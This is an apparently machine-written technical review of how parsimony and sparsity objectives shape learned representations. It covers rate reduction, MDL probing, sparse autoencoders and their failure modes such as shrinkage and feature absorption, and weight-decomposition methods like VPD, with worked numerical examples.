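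### Parsimony as a design principle

Yi Ma, one of the paper's co-authors, has since extended rate reduction into a wider research programme. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) proposes that representations should be both compact, so that they take little space to store, and structured, so that they are efficient to use. These two goals can conflict. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook from Ma's group, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) point out that the shortest possible codes look almost random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression.

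The book claims that compression unifies most methods of learning representations, and that network architectures can be derived from it. It treats each layer as one step of an algorithm that improves the coding rate, and argues that this makes the network a "white box" that mathematics can fully explain. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) applies the idea to transformers in an architecture called CRATE. The derivation explains why each layer has its form, but training still determines the weights, and someone would have to work out what the learned directions represent.

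The experiments give the objective itself moderate support. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained for rate reduction classified 94.0% of test images correctly, against 93.9% with the usual cross-entropy loss. Each class occupied about 10 to 12 dimensions, many more than under cross-entropy. The gap in accuracy widened when Yu and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones:

| Corrupted labels | Cross-entropy | Rate reduction |
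|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| 30% | 79.2% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 84.3% |

Yu and colleagues don't settle the reason. The objective alone can't explain it, because its maximum for corrupted labels would group each mislabelled image with the class it was wrongly assigned. They infer from the rates during training that the network compressed only the correctly labelled images, which suggests that training ended before reaching the maximum.

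Without labels, the method treats altered copies of one image, such as crops, as a class. Optimisation stalled when ΔR was maximised directly in this setting, and clustering the resulting features matched the true CIFAR-10 classes for 57.0% of images. Rescaling part of the objective raised this to 68.4%. A later version, SimDINO, keeps the coding rate of the whole set of features but replaces the class rates with a measure of similarity that takes less compute. Buchanan and colleagues report that a linear classifier on SimDINO's features reached 77.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset, compared with 76.3% for DINO, a widely used method. DINO's training also diverged on a larger network, while SimDINO's did not.

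*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) applies a layer based on CRATE to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. It replaces one layer of the agent's networks with this layer and reports significant improvements on simulated bodies with many joints. Such results show that the objective and its layers can be useful, but they don't test whether parsimony is the reason.

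The designer still has to choose ε, much as they would a bin width. Buchanan and colleagues describe grouping 358 noisy points, drawn from two lines and a plane, by minimising the total coding length. A very large ε put all the points in one group, a very small ε put each point in its own group, and an ε close to the noise level gave the correct three groups. A designer usually doesn't know the noise level beforehand, and Buchanan and colleagues know of no rigorous theory that explains the sharp changes between these regimes.

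### Being easy to read

We can also measure a representation's simplicity by how hard it is for a decoder to extract information from it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. The probe's accuracy alone can be misleading, because a powerful probe may learn to compute a property that the activations don't make explicit.

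Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* therefore proposed measuring description length. Alice and Bob now both have the representations, and Alice sends only the labels, using the variational or the prequential code. A representation is easy to read if her total message is short, which happens when the probe needs few precisely specified weights (in the variational code) or few training examples (in the prequential code). Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed and gave more stable results than accuracy did.

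Two representations can hold exactly the same information and still differ in this cost. Take random strings of 20 bits, with parity as the target. One representation is the string itself, and the other replaces the last bit with the parity of the whole string. You can compute either from the other, so both hold 20 bits about the input and 1 bit about the target. If each bit is written as −1 or 1, they also have the same coding rate over all possible strings, and a ΔR of zero. Sending the parities of 1,000 strings then takes:

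| What the probe may use | Original string | Parity in the last place |
|---|---|---|
| Any one coordinate | about 1,000 bits | 4.3 bits |
| The parity of any set of coordinates | 20 bits | 20 bits |

If the probe can use only one coordinate, specifying which of the 20 holds the parity takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and the labels then need no further bits. In the original string, no single coordinate predicts parity better than chance. If the probe can take the parity of any set of coordinates, it has 2²⁰ sets to choose from, so specifying one takes 20 bits for either representation. How easy a representation is to read therefore depends on the family of probes, just as the length of a program depends on its language.

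A reward model computes its score with a final linear layer, so whether its representation counts as simple mostly depends on whether that layer can compute the quality of an answer from it.

### The encoder that nobody counts

Moving the parity into the last place makes the target easy to read, but the encoder has to compute the parity first. The probe's description length, mutual information and coding rate don't count this computation, because they depend on the representations and labels, not on how the encoder produced them.

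Networks can memorise random labels, so a representation can measure as simple even when its encoder is complex. For example, one encoder could map each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to one of ten perpendicular directions according to its true class, and a second could do the same with randomly assigned labels, equally many of each. Each representation holds 3.32 bits about the input, all of them about the label its encoder was trained on. The coding rates are equal, and the same short decoder reads both. But the second encoder has to store about 166,000 bits of arbitrary labels, while the first can use regularities in the images. The first may therefore work well on new images, where the second can do no better than chance.

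The theory of rate reduction has the same gap. Buchanan and colleagues give a theorem that gradient descent almost always reaches a well-structured solution, but it applies to a version of the problem that adjusts the features directly, without a network. It doesn't establish that a network, let alone a simple one, can produce those features.

The book does address the cost of the code. If L(E) is the length of the coding scheme and L(E(xᵢ)) is the length of the code for input xᵢ, then the average cost over N inputs is

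(1/N) × [ L(E) + Σ L(E(xᵢ)) ]

With a fixed scheme and enough inputs, L(E)/N becomes negligible, so the book drops it. The number of inputs needed depends on the scheme. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, with 128 coordinates and ε² = 0.5, the coding rate can't exceed 101 bits per image. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and stating them at 32 bits each takes about 7,000 bits per training image. As with the two-part codes, this is a loose upper bound on the encoder's complexity, but without a better code we can't assume the true figure is negligible.

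Dropping L(E) also undermines the book's claim that the length of any code for an object exceeds its Kolmogorov complexity. A scheme whose codebook contains a random file can encode that file in one bit, like the machine with the file built in. Only the combined length of the codebook and the code is an upper bound on the file's complexity, up to a constant.

Whether to count the encoder's description length depends on what the encoder learned from. Suppose a representation has 1,024 coordinates, one of which records which answer is longer and another which answer is correct. Naming either coordinate takes 10 bits, so the length rule and the correctness rule are equally simple to state. Because the correctness rule makes fewer errors, the expected total number of bits for the rule and its errors is lower from the first comparison. When stated from the raw text, the correctness rule took 190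 bits more than the length rule and needed about 490 comparisons to reach a lower total.

If the language model learned to check arithmetic from other text, leaving out those 190 bits is reasonable because they didn't have to come from the comparisons, but if the encoder learned from the comparisons themselves, leaving them out favours whichever rule it learned, even a bad one. A prequential code that starts from the raw text and trains the encoder and decoder together avoids this, because it counts the extra bits needed to send the early labels while both are still learning.

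## What do sparsity penalties do to the features they find?

A language model's raw activations are dense, whereas most numbers in a sparse code are zero. A single unit in the model often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by using a separate direction in activation space for each concept and letting the directions overlap slightly. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) suggests that the activation for the token "Canada" may be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

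A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to recover these directions. Researchers also apply sparsity to a network's parameters and to the factors of a reward, but much of the evidence on what sparsity penalties do comes from SAEs.

### From readability to L0 to L1

An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The hidden units z are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in x. Each latent has a direction, stored in W_dec, and together these directions form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active, plus a constant. In the classic version, training minimises

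‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty on the latents.

The L1 penalty is a proxy for L0, here the number of active latents, and L0 is a proxy for readability, which is what the designer wants. Each proxy causes its own problems.

### How L1 shrinks activations

Suppose a feature is present in the network with strength m, and one latent, with activation z, has exactly the right direction, with length 1. The part of the loss that depends on this latent is (m − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = m − λ/2, or at zero if m is below λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak activations, as intended, but also makes every remaining activation too small by λ/2. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with identifying this shrinkage in SAEs, and notes that Tibshirani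 described it as a property of L1 penalties in 1996.

The table compares L1 with two alternatives for three features with perpendicular directions:

| Strength in the network | L1, λ = 0.4 | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All three methods have an L0 of 2, but the L1 method has three times the error. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes this to a mismatch between L0, which designers care about, and L1, which training optimises. At any L0, an SAE can lower its loss by accepting a worse reconstruction in return for a smaller L1 penalty. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the resulting distortion can also worsen the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

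An SAE could also lower the L1 penalty by rescaling, as a ReLU network can. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the directions.

Gated SAEs use one path to select the active latents and another to estimate their strength, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first. TopK SAEs need no penalty, because they keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero, though it still needs a penalty to keep L0 low. These methods reduce or avoid shrinkage, but they all still limit the number of active latents, so they won't help make latents readable if a low L0 doesn't.

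### The letter feature that skips "short"

Suppose 1,000 tokens in a text begin with S, and 100 of them are the word "short". If an SAE has one latent for the letter and another for the word, the letter latent fires 1,000 times and the word latent 100 times, for a total of 1,100 activations. The SAE can produce the same reconstruction with 1,000 activations by adding the letter's direction to the word latent's direction and switching the letter latent off whenever the word is "short". The letter latent then fires 900 times and the word latent 100 times.

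Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. The letter latent now represents "starts with S, except for 'short'", but anyone who looks only at the tokens where it fires will label it "starts with S". A single encoder layer can compute the exception by subtracting the "short" direction from the letter direction, so that the latent receives 1 for "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

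The L1 penalty also rewards absorption, though by less. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length 1.41, so one activation of 1.41 replaces two activations of 1. The total penalty falls from 1,100 to 1,041. Switching from L1 to TopK fixes shrinkage but still leaves an incentive for absorption, because absorption frees one of the k places for another latent.

Chanin and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 combined the directions of both features. The other two latents stayed correct. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

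To look for absorption in a real model, they tested how well SAEs identified the first letters of words, a task where the right answer is known. They used Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. They also trained linear probes to read the first letter from the same activations, and no SAE matched the probes. The letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to miss many of the right words but rarely fire on the wrong ones, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to catch more of the right words but also fire on more of the wrong ones.

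In one SAE, a latent looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short". A latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent had only about a fifth of the S latent's similarity to the probe direction for the letter, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. Removing the letter's direction from the "short" latent eliminated this effect.

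They then measured how often this happens by looking for words where the probe identified the letter correctly but every latent for that letter stayed at zero. Such a word counted as absorption if one other latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on other language models.

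These rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases where several latents share the letter's direction or where the main latent fires only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

Feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones, can be harmless. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for words that begin with a capital L and a lowercase l, and someone can find both and combine them. With absorption, the main latent misses some cases that latents for particular words capture instead, and inspecting the main latent doesn't reveal them. A latent used to monitor a model for deception may therefore fail to activate in some of the cases it seems to cover.

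### Setting L0 too low

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. This treats L0 as a free choice, with lower values giving simpler but less accurate descriptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the number of features present in an average activation. An SAE with a lower L0 can reduce its error by mixing features together.

Suppose an SAE has two latents but may use only one for each input. Out of 1,000 inputs, 80 contain both feature A and feature B, 10 contain only A, 10 contain only B, and the rest contain neither. The features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If one latent represents A and the other B, the SAE leaves out one feature on each of the 80 shared inputs, for a total squared error of 80. If the second latent instead points halfway between A and B, it reconstructs all 80 perfectly. The only remaining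 error is 0.5 on each of the 10 inputs with B alone, so the total falls to 5, but neither latent represents B by itself.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 limited to 5, a trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A designer comparing them on the usual plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the SAE with the correct directions.

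When L0 is too low, the correct solution is provably not a local minimum of the error, so the optimiser is not the cause of the mixed latents. In a smaller test with a correct L0 of 2, training started from the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8 and moved away from it. Setting L0 too high also led to mixed latents, but many others stayed correct. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when L0 was lowered to the right value during training, but one that started too low never fully recovered.

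Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so it has to be estimated from indirect signs. Latents that mix the same features have similar directions, so the average similarity between directions should rise when L0 is wrong. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks when L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

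The value of 200 is only a rough guide. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are too low. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues had found the cleanest latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though the best L0 differed between letters. The two studies used different SAEs and tasks, but the best L0 may also depend on the concept. In one SAE with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the value was too high for some latents and too low for others. It also makes sense to speak of a correct L0 only if activations are sums of a few separate directions.

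### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose replacing L0 with description length. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a language model's activations to within some tolerance. She sends the dictionary once, and then tells him for each token which latents are active and how strongly. If the dictionary has D latents and each strength takes B bits, the description length per token is at most about

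L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Using fewer active latents (a lower L0) shortens the message, but reaching the same accuracy then usually requires a larger dictionary, so each latent takes more bits to identify.

The paper's main example is an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. With 7 bits for the strength of each active latent, the SAE needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The paper also considers a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. It gives 13,993 bits for this case, but that appears to be a slip, because naming the entry takes 1,999 bits and the paper multiplies this by 7 instead of adding 7. The formula gives 2,006 bits, so the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE because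 it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are exact.

An experiment on MNIST digits compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had latents for small spots. An SAE of intermediate sparsity gave the shortest description of the data, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

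However, a short description may not be readable. A decoder whose latents interact in complicated ways might compress the activations further, but readers would then have to consider the latents in combination. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations.

Description length can also limit unnecessary splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of tokens. An SAE can use two latents, one for each feature, or three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both". If a latent is active with probability p, stating whether it is active takes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. The totals per token are:

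| | L0 | Bits if both occur in 1% of tokens | L0 | Bits if both occur in 5% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Three latents | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.15 | 0.859 |

L0 favours three latents in both cases, but description length favours them only in the second, where the features occur together often enough to justify a separate latent.

Description length can also favour absorption, where the latent for the letter S does not fire on "short" because that word has its own latent. Suppose the text with 1,000 words that begin with S has 10,000 tokens in total. Stating when each latent is active takes 5,173 bits with absorption and 5,498 bits if the letter latent also fires on "short".

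Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, so that the code includes a specific latent only when its more general parent is active. With "short" as a child of the letter, the separate latents take 5,159 bits, slightly fewer than the absorbed ones. But if the code for the absorbed latents also used the fact that they never fire together, it would need 5,159 bits too. Each pair of latents determines the other, so an ideal code gives both pairs the same length. The tree helps because it builds in a preference for unbroken categories, so the result again depends on the choice of code.

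Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that, in practice, the method can't choose the best L0 for a dictionary of a given size. It compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, but changing L0 at a fixed size also changes the error.

### Which costs to count

Even when two SAEs have equal error, their ranking by simplicity can depend on which parts of the message we count. If one uses 32 of 16,384 latents per token and the other uses 20 of 1,048,576, the second is simpler by L0.

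Naming the active latents takes log₂ C(D, L0) bits, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. That is 330 bits for the first SAE and 339 for the second, so the first is now slightly simpler. The approximation L0 × log₂ D gives 448 and 400 bits, which makes the second look simpler again. It is too high because it also includes the bits needed to encode the order in which Alice lists the latents, which Bob doesn't need.

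The table adds 7 bits for each strength, and a dictionary with 768 numbers per latent at 8 bits each. All figures are in bits per token:

| | 32 of 16,384 | 20 of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the active latents | 330 | 339 |
| Strengths | 224 | 140 |
| Dictionary, shared over 10 million tokens | 10 | 644 |
| **Total for 10 million tokens** | **564** | **1,123** |
| Dictionary, shared over 1 billion tokens | 0.1 | 6 |
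| **Total for 1 billion tokens** | **554** | **485** |

After about 84 million tokens, the larger dictionary saves more bits than it adds. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length because the bits it adds per token become negligible with enough data. That makes sense for sending activations, but it is less clear that it makes sense for readability. Someone who wants to understand the whole dictionary has to work out what a million latents mean, however many tokens the model processes. Someone studying a few texts, though, needs to understand only the latents active in them.

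### Penalising the dictionary in use

L0 and L1 also ignore how many different latents an SAE uses across a dataset. If 100 inputs each need one activation of strength 1, the L1 penalty is 100 whether they all share one latent or each have their own. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, add a term that distinguishes these cases:

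‖X − DR‖² + λ₁ Σ |R_ki| + λ₂ Σ_k max_i |R_ki|

Here X contains the data, D is now the dictionary itself, and R_ki is the strength of dictionary entry k on input i. The new term adds up each entry's highest activation, so it equals 1 if the 100 inputs share an entry and 100 if they don't. An earlier version, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), interprets the objective as a two-part code, in which the new term is the description length of the model, and the reconstruction error and the L1 term together are the description length of the data.

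An entry's highest activation is itself a proxy for whether the entry is in use. An entry that never exceeds 0.1 adds a tenth as much to the penalty as one that reaches 1, so the penalty can also shrink an entry's strongest activations.

In a test on small greyscale patches from CIFAR-100 images, with 128 dictionary entries available, this method used 19 entries and had an error of 0.099. A JumpReLU SAE used 61 entries and had an error of 0.104. The difference in error was smaller than the variation between runs, so the clearer gain is the smaller dictionary. Training took 44 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the SAE.

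The new term penalizes rare entries most. Per unit of total activation, it is 1,000 times as large for an entry active on one input as for an entry equally active on 1,000 inputs. The 2026 paper argues that rarely used entries probably reflect noise. That may be true of image patches, but a rare feature in a language model could be what a safety researcher is looking for. The experiments measured image reconstruction and the compression of visual inputs for vision-language models, not whether people could understand the entries.

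### Features with more than one dimension

Ordinary SAEs assume that each concept is a single direction, but some concepts vary in ways that one direction cannot capture. For example, the orientation of a curve in an image varies around a circle, which an SAE covers with many latents, each for a narrow range of angles. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) instead group the dictionary's directions into blocks and limit how many blocks are active, but allow every direction within an active block to be used.

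Grouping directions into blocks greatly reduces the number of bits needed to identify the active ones. If 16,384 directions form 4,096 blocks of four, identifying 8 active blocks takes 81 bits, while identifying 32 separate directions takes 330. Larger blocks also leave less reconstruction error, but each active block requires more numbers.

Fel and colleagues compared description lengths for different block sizes on DINOv3, a large vision model. They counted the bits needed to specify the active blocks, the numbers within them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. They allowed 20% error in the activations because that much barely affected image classification. The description was shortest with 2 to 4 directions per block. Blocks with as many as 16 directions used only about three on average. The results were similar with 10% error, which matters because estimating depth in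 an image requires greater accuracy.

They also tested the method on synthetic data made by adding together points from lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks captured 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while a TopK SAE captured about 53%. The data fit the method's assumption, so this test doesn't show that the assumption holds in real networks, but results on trained vision models give it some support. In InceptionV1, an older image network, a single block covered every orientation of a curve, where earlier studies had found many separate neurons and latents. On DINOv3, the best single block for identifying an ImageNet class did better than the best single SAE latent.

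One of the method's three versions uses a penalty that shrinks every block towards zero, much as L1 shrinks single latents. The other two avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of blocks.

Blocks are also harder to interpret than single latents. The size of a block's activation indicates how strongly a concept is present, but finding where an input lies within the concept requires further analysis of the block. The description length does not include that analysis.

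### Do better sparsity scores help in practice?

Designers usually want an SAE for a practical purpose, such as detecting a concept or changing a model's behaviour. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs on language models, therefore includes tasks such as detecting concepts from a few latents, removing a spurious correlation and making a model unlearn something. The suite also measures absorption, and its developers explored an evaluation based on description length.

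Evidence from such tasks gives little reason to prefer the lowest L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Bussmann and colleagues, in which SAEs with a low L0 did worse on practical tasks. They also report that Kantamneni and colleagues, as well as Wu and colleagues, found that SAEs did worse than supervised baselines, simpler methods trained on labelled examples. The first-letter probes that outperformed every Gemma Scope SAE are one such baseline.

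Defenders reply that some of these failures come from how people set up and use SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 partly explains why steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by activating a latent, has had disappointing results. If a latent mixes several features, activating it may push the model towards combinations that never occur in its training data, such as a token that stands for a dog, a cat and a fish at once. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov instead blame the choice of latents in their 2025 paper *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*.

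SAEs also don't need labels, so they may turn up concepts that nobody was looking for, whereas a supervised probe can find only a concept that someone has collected examples of. This is a good reason to use SAEs for exploration, but it doesn't help someone who already has labels and needs a reliable detector.

The explanation based on L0 is easier to test. If a badly chosen L0 causes the gap between SAEs and supervised probes, setting L0 correctly should shrink or close it. The classification results that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present as evidence compare SAEs with one another. They support an L0 of around 200 for those models, but settling the dispute would require comparing the same SAEs with supervised probes on the same tasks.

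## Can simplicity be demanded of a network's computation?

An SAE's description length, like the other measures of a representation, leaves out the computation that produced the activations. If one latent fires whenever the arithmetic in an answer is correct, we can infer that the model has checked the arithmetic. But we need a description of the weights in earlier layers to find out whether it adds the numbers or recalls the result.

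Training a transcoder comes closer to demanding simplicity of a network's computation. A transcoder is a wide network with sparse latents that imitates one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Its latents stand for steps in a computation, but they need not be the model's own steps. Suppose one layer computes whether A and B are both true, and a later layer combines the result with C. A cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several later layers at once, could compute "A and B and C" in a single step. In a toy model with known logic, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that these transcoders can rewrite deep circuits as sums of shallow ones, which match the model's behaviour but hide how the model produces it.

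Parameter decomposition describes a model's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but removing the weights that store it should not change the network's output on inputs that don't use it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with SPD, which needs less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to extend the approach to a small language model.

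VPD has four requirements. The components must add up to the original weights (parameter-faithful), and as few as possible should be needed for any one input (minimal). Any set that includes the needed components must reproduce the model's output (mechanistically faithful). Each component should involve as little machinery as possible (simple).

### Splitting up the weights

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

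W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v_c and outputs that multiple of u_c. If v_c is (1, 0) and u_c is (2, 1), the input (3, 5) produces 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). The input (0, 5) produces zero, so the subcomponent contributes nothing to processing it. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The subcomponents and a remainder add up exactly to the matrix, and a penalty keeps the remainder small.

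In APD, each component was a full set of weights for the whole model, so 1,000 components took 1,000 times the model's memory. APD also aimed to minimise the total rank of the components in use, penalising their singular values raised to a power below 1 as a surrogate for rank. Rank-one subcomponents make that penalty unnecessary, but a mechanism that spans several layers then has to be assembled from separate subcomponents.

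### Finding the parts an input needs

APD estimated each component's importance from gradients, kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained their sum to match the model's output. A designer rarely knows the right k beforehand, and gradient estimates are often poor.

SPD and VPD instead train a separate function to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

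m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the model's output should stay the same whichever value it takes.

The function could pass this test by predicting 1 everywhere, so another term penalises Σ gᵖ. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the penalty easier to optimise at first and closer to a count of the needed subcomponents by the end.

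### Removing the other parts in any combination

Suppose a network has a single weight of 6 and only two inputs. A spurious decomposition splits the weight into three components, 6, 6 and −6, and marks a different 6 as needed for each input and the −6 as never needed. If we remove all the unneeded components together, the weight is 6 for both inputs and the output is perfect. With a million inputs, the same method gives a lookup table with a million components, and we learn nothing about the network from any of them.

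Removing the unneeded components one at a time reveals that they cancel each other. If we remove only the −6, the weight becomes 12, and if we remove only the unneeded 6, it becomes 0. For an input of 1, the squared error is 0 when we remove both, 6 on average with random masks, and 36 in the worst case.

The error under random masks, which SPD uses, can be far below the worst case when there are many subcomponents. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Random masks typically cause an error of about 0.3, but keeping only the upward shifts causes an error of 5. VPD therefore also trains against an adversary that searches for the most damaging masks. When Bushnaq and colleagues left the adversary out, some masks made the model do worse than random guessing.

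An unlimited adversary would make the test too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add small errors that normally cancel out, and an adversary could keep only the errors of one sign. VPD therefore limits how finely the adversary can tailor its masks to individual inputs. During evaluation, for example, the adversary must use the same masks for every text in a batch. The paper leaves open how much robustness a decomposition needs.

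### When one part does two jobs

Limiting subcomponents to rank one doesn't guarantee that each does only one job. Suppose one circuit reads direction a, another reads direction b, and both write to direction u. Their sum, u(a + b)ᵀ, also has rank one. If the two circuits are never needed on the same input, counting the needed subcomponents doesn't favor separating them either, because the total is the same whether they are merged or separate. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some decompositions.

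VPD therefore adds a frequency-minimality loss, which penalises a subcomponent more per use if it is needed more often:

L_freq = (1/N) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

Here N is the number of token positions in the batch, and s_c is the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over those positions. Suppose each circuit is needed at 100 positions and the two never coincide. Before dividing by N, the penalties are:

| Decomposition | Count of needed subcomponents | Frequency penalty |
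|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent for both circuits | 200 | 1,530 |
| One for each circuit | 200 | 1,332 |
| One for each position | 200 | 200 |

The count is the same in every row, while the frequency penalty favours separating the circuits. When the frequency penalty has half the weight of the count, as in VPD, separating the circuits gives a lower total penalty if they coincide at fewer than about 18 positions, and merging them does if they coincide at more.

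The last row, a lookup table, has the lowest frequency penalty. Only the ablation tests rule out that decomposition, so using the penalty without them would be harmful.

The logarithm can be justified in terms of description length. A small error in a subcomponent's weights does damage wherever the model needs that subcomponent, so the weights must be more precise the more often it is needed. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent needed four times as often takes one more bit per weight. The formula counts these bits again at every use, as if each input's explanation had to stand alone. If Alice sent Bob the whole dictionary once, one merged subcomponent would take fewer bits than two separate ones, and the preference would reverse. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

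The three methods share the same goals but specify them differently:

| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Full set of weights | Rank-one matrix | Rank-one matrix, plus a remainder |
| Needed components | Top k by gradient estimate | Learned causal importance | Learned causal importance |
| Ablation test | Remove all the others together | Random masks | Random and adversarial masks |
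| Simplicity | Penalty on singular values | Rank one by construction | Rank one and frequency penalty |

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 remained in use, and on average the model needed 205 of them per token position.

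The table shows the model's loss on new text with different subcomponents switched on, always without the remainder. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
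| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The needed subcomponents alone therefore perform like a much less trained version of the model. The decomposition is also only partly robust. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 25.3 after 160 steps. Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8 in the usual natural-log units, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents still severely disrupt the model's predictions.

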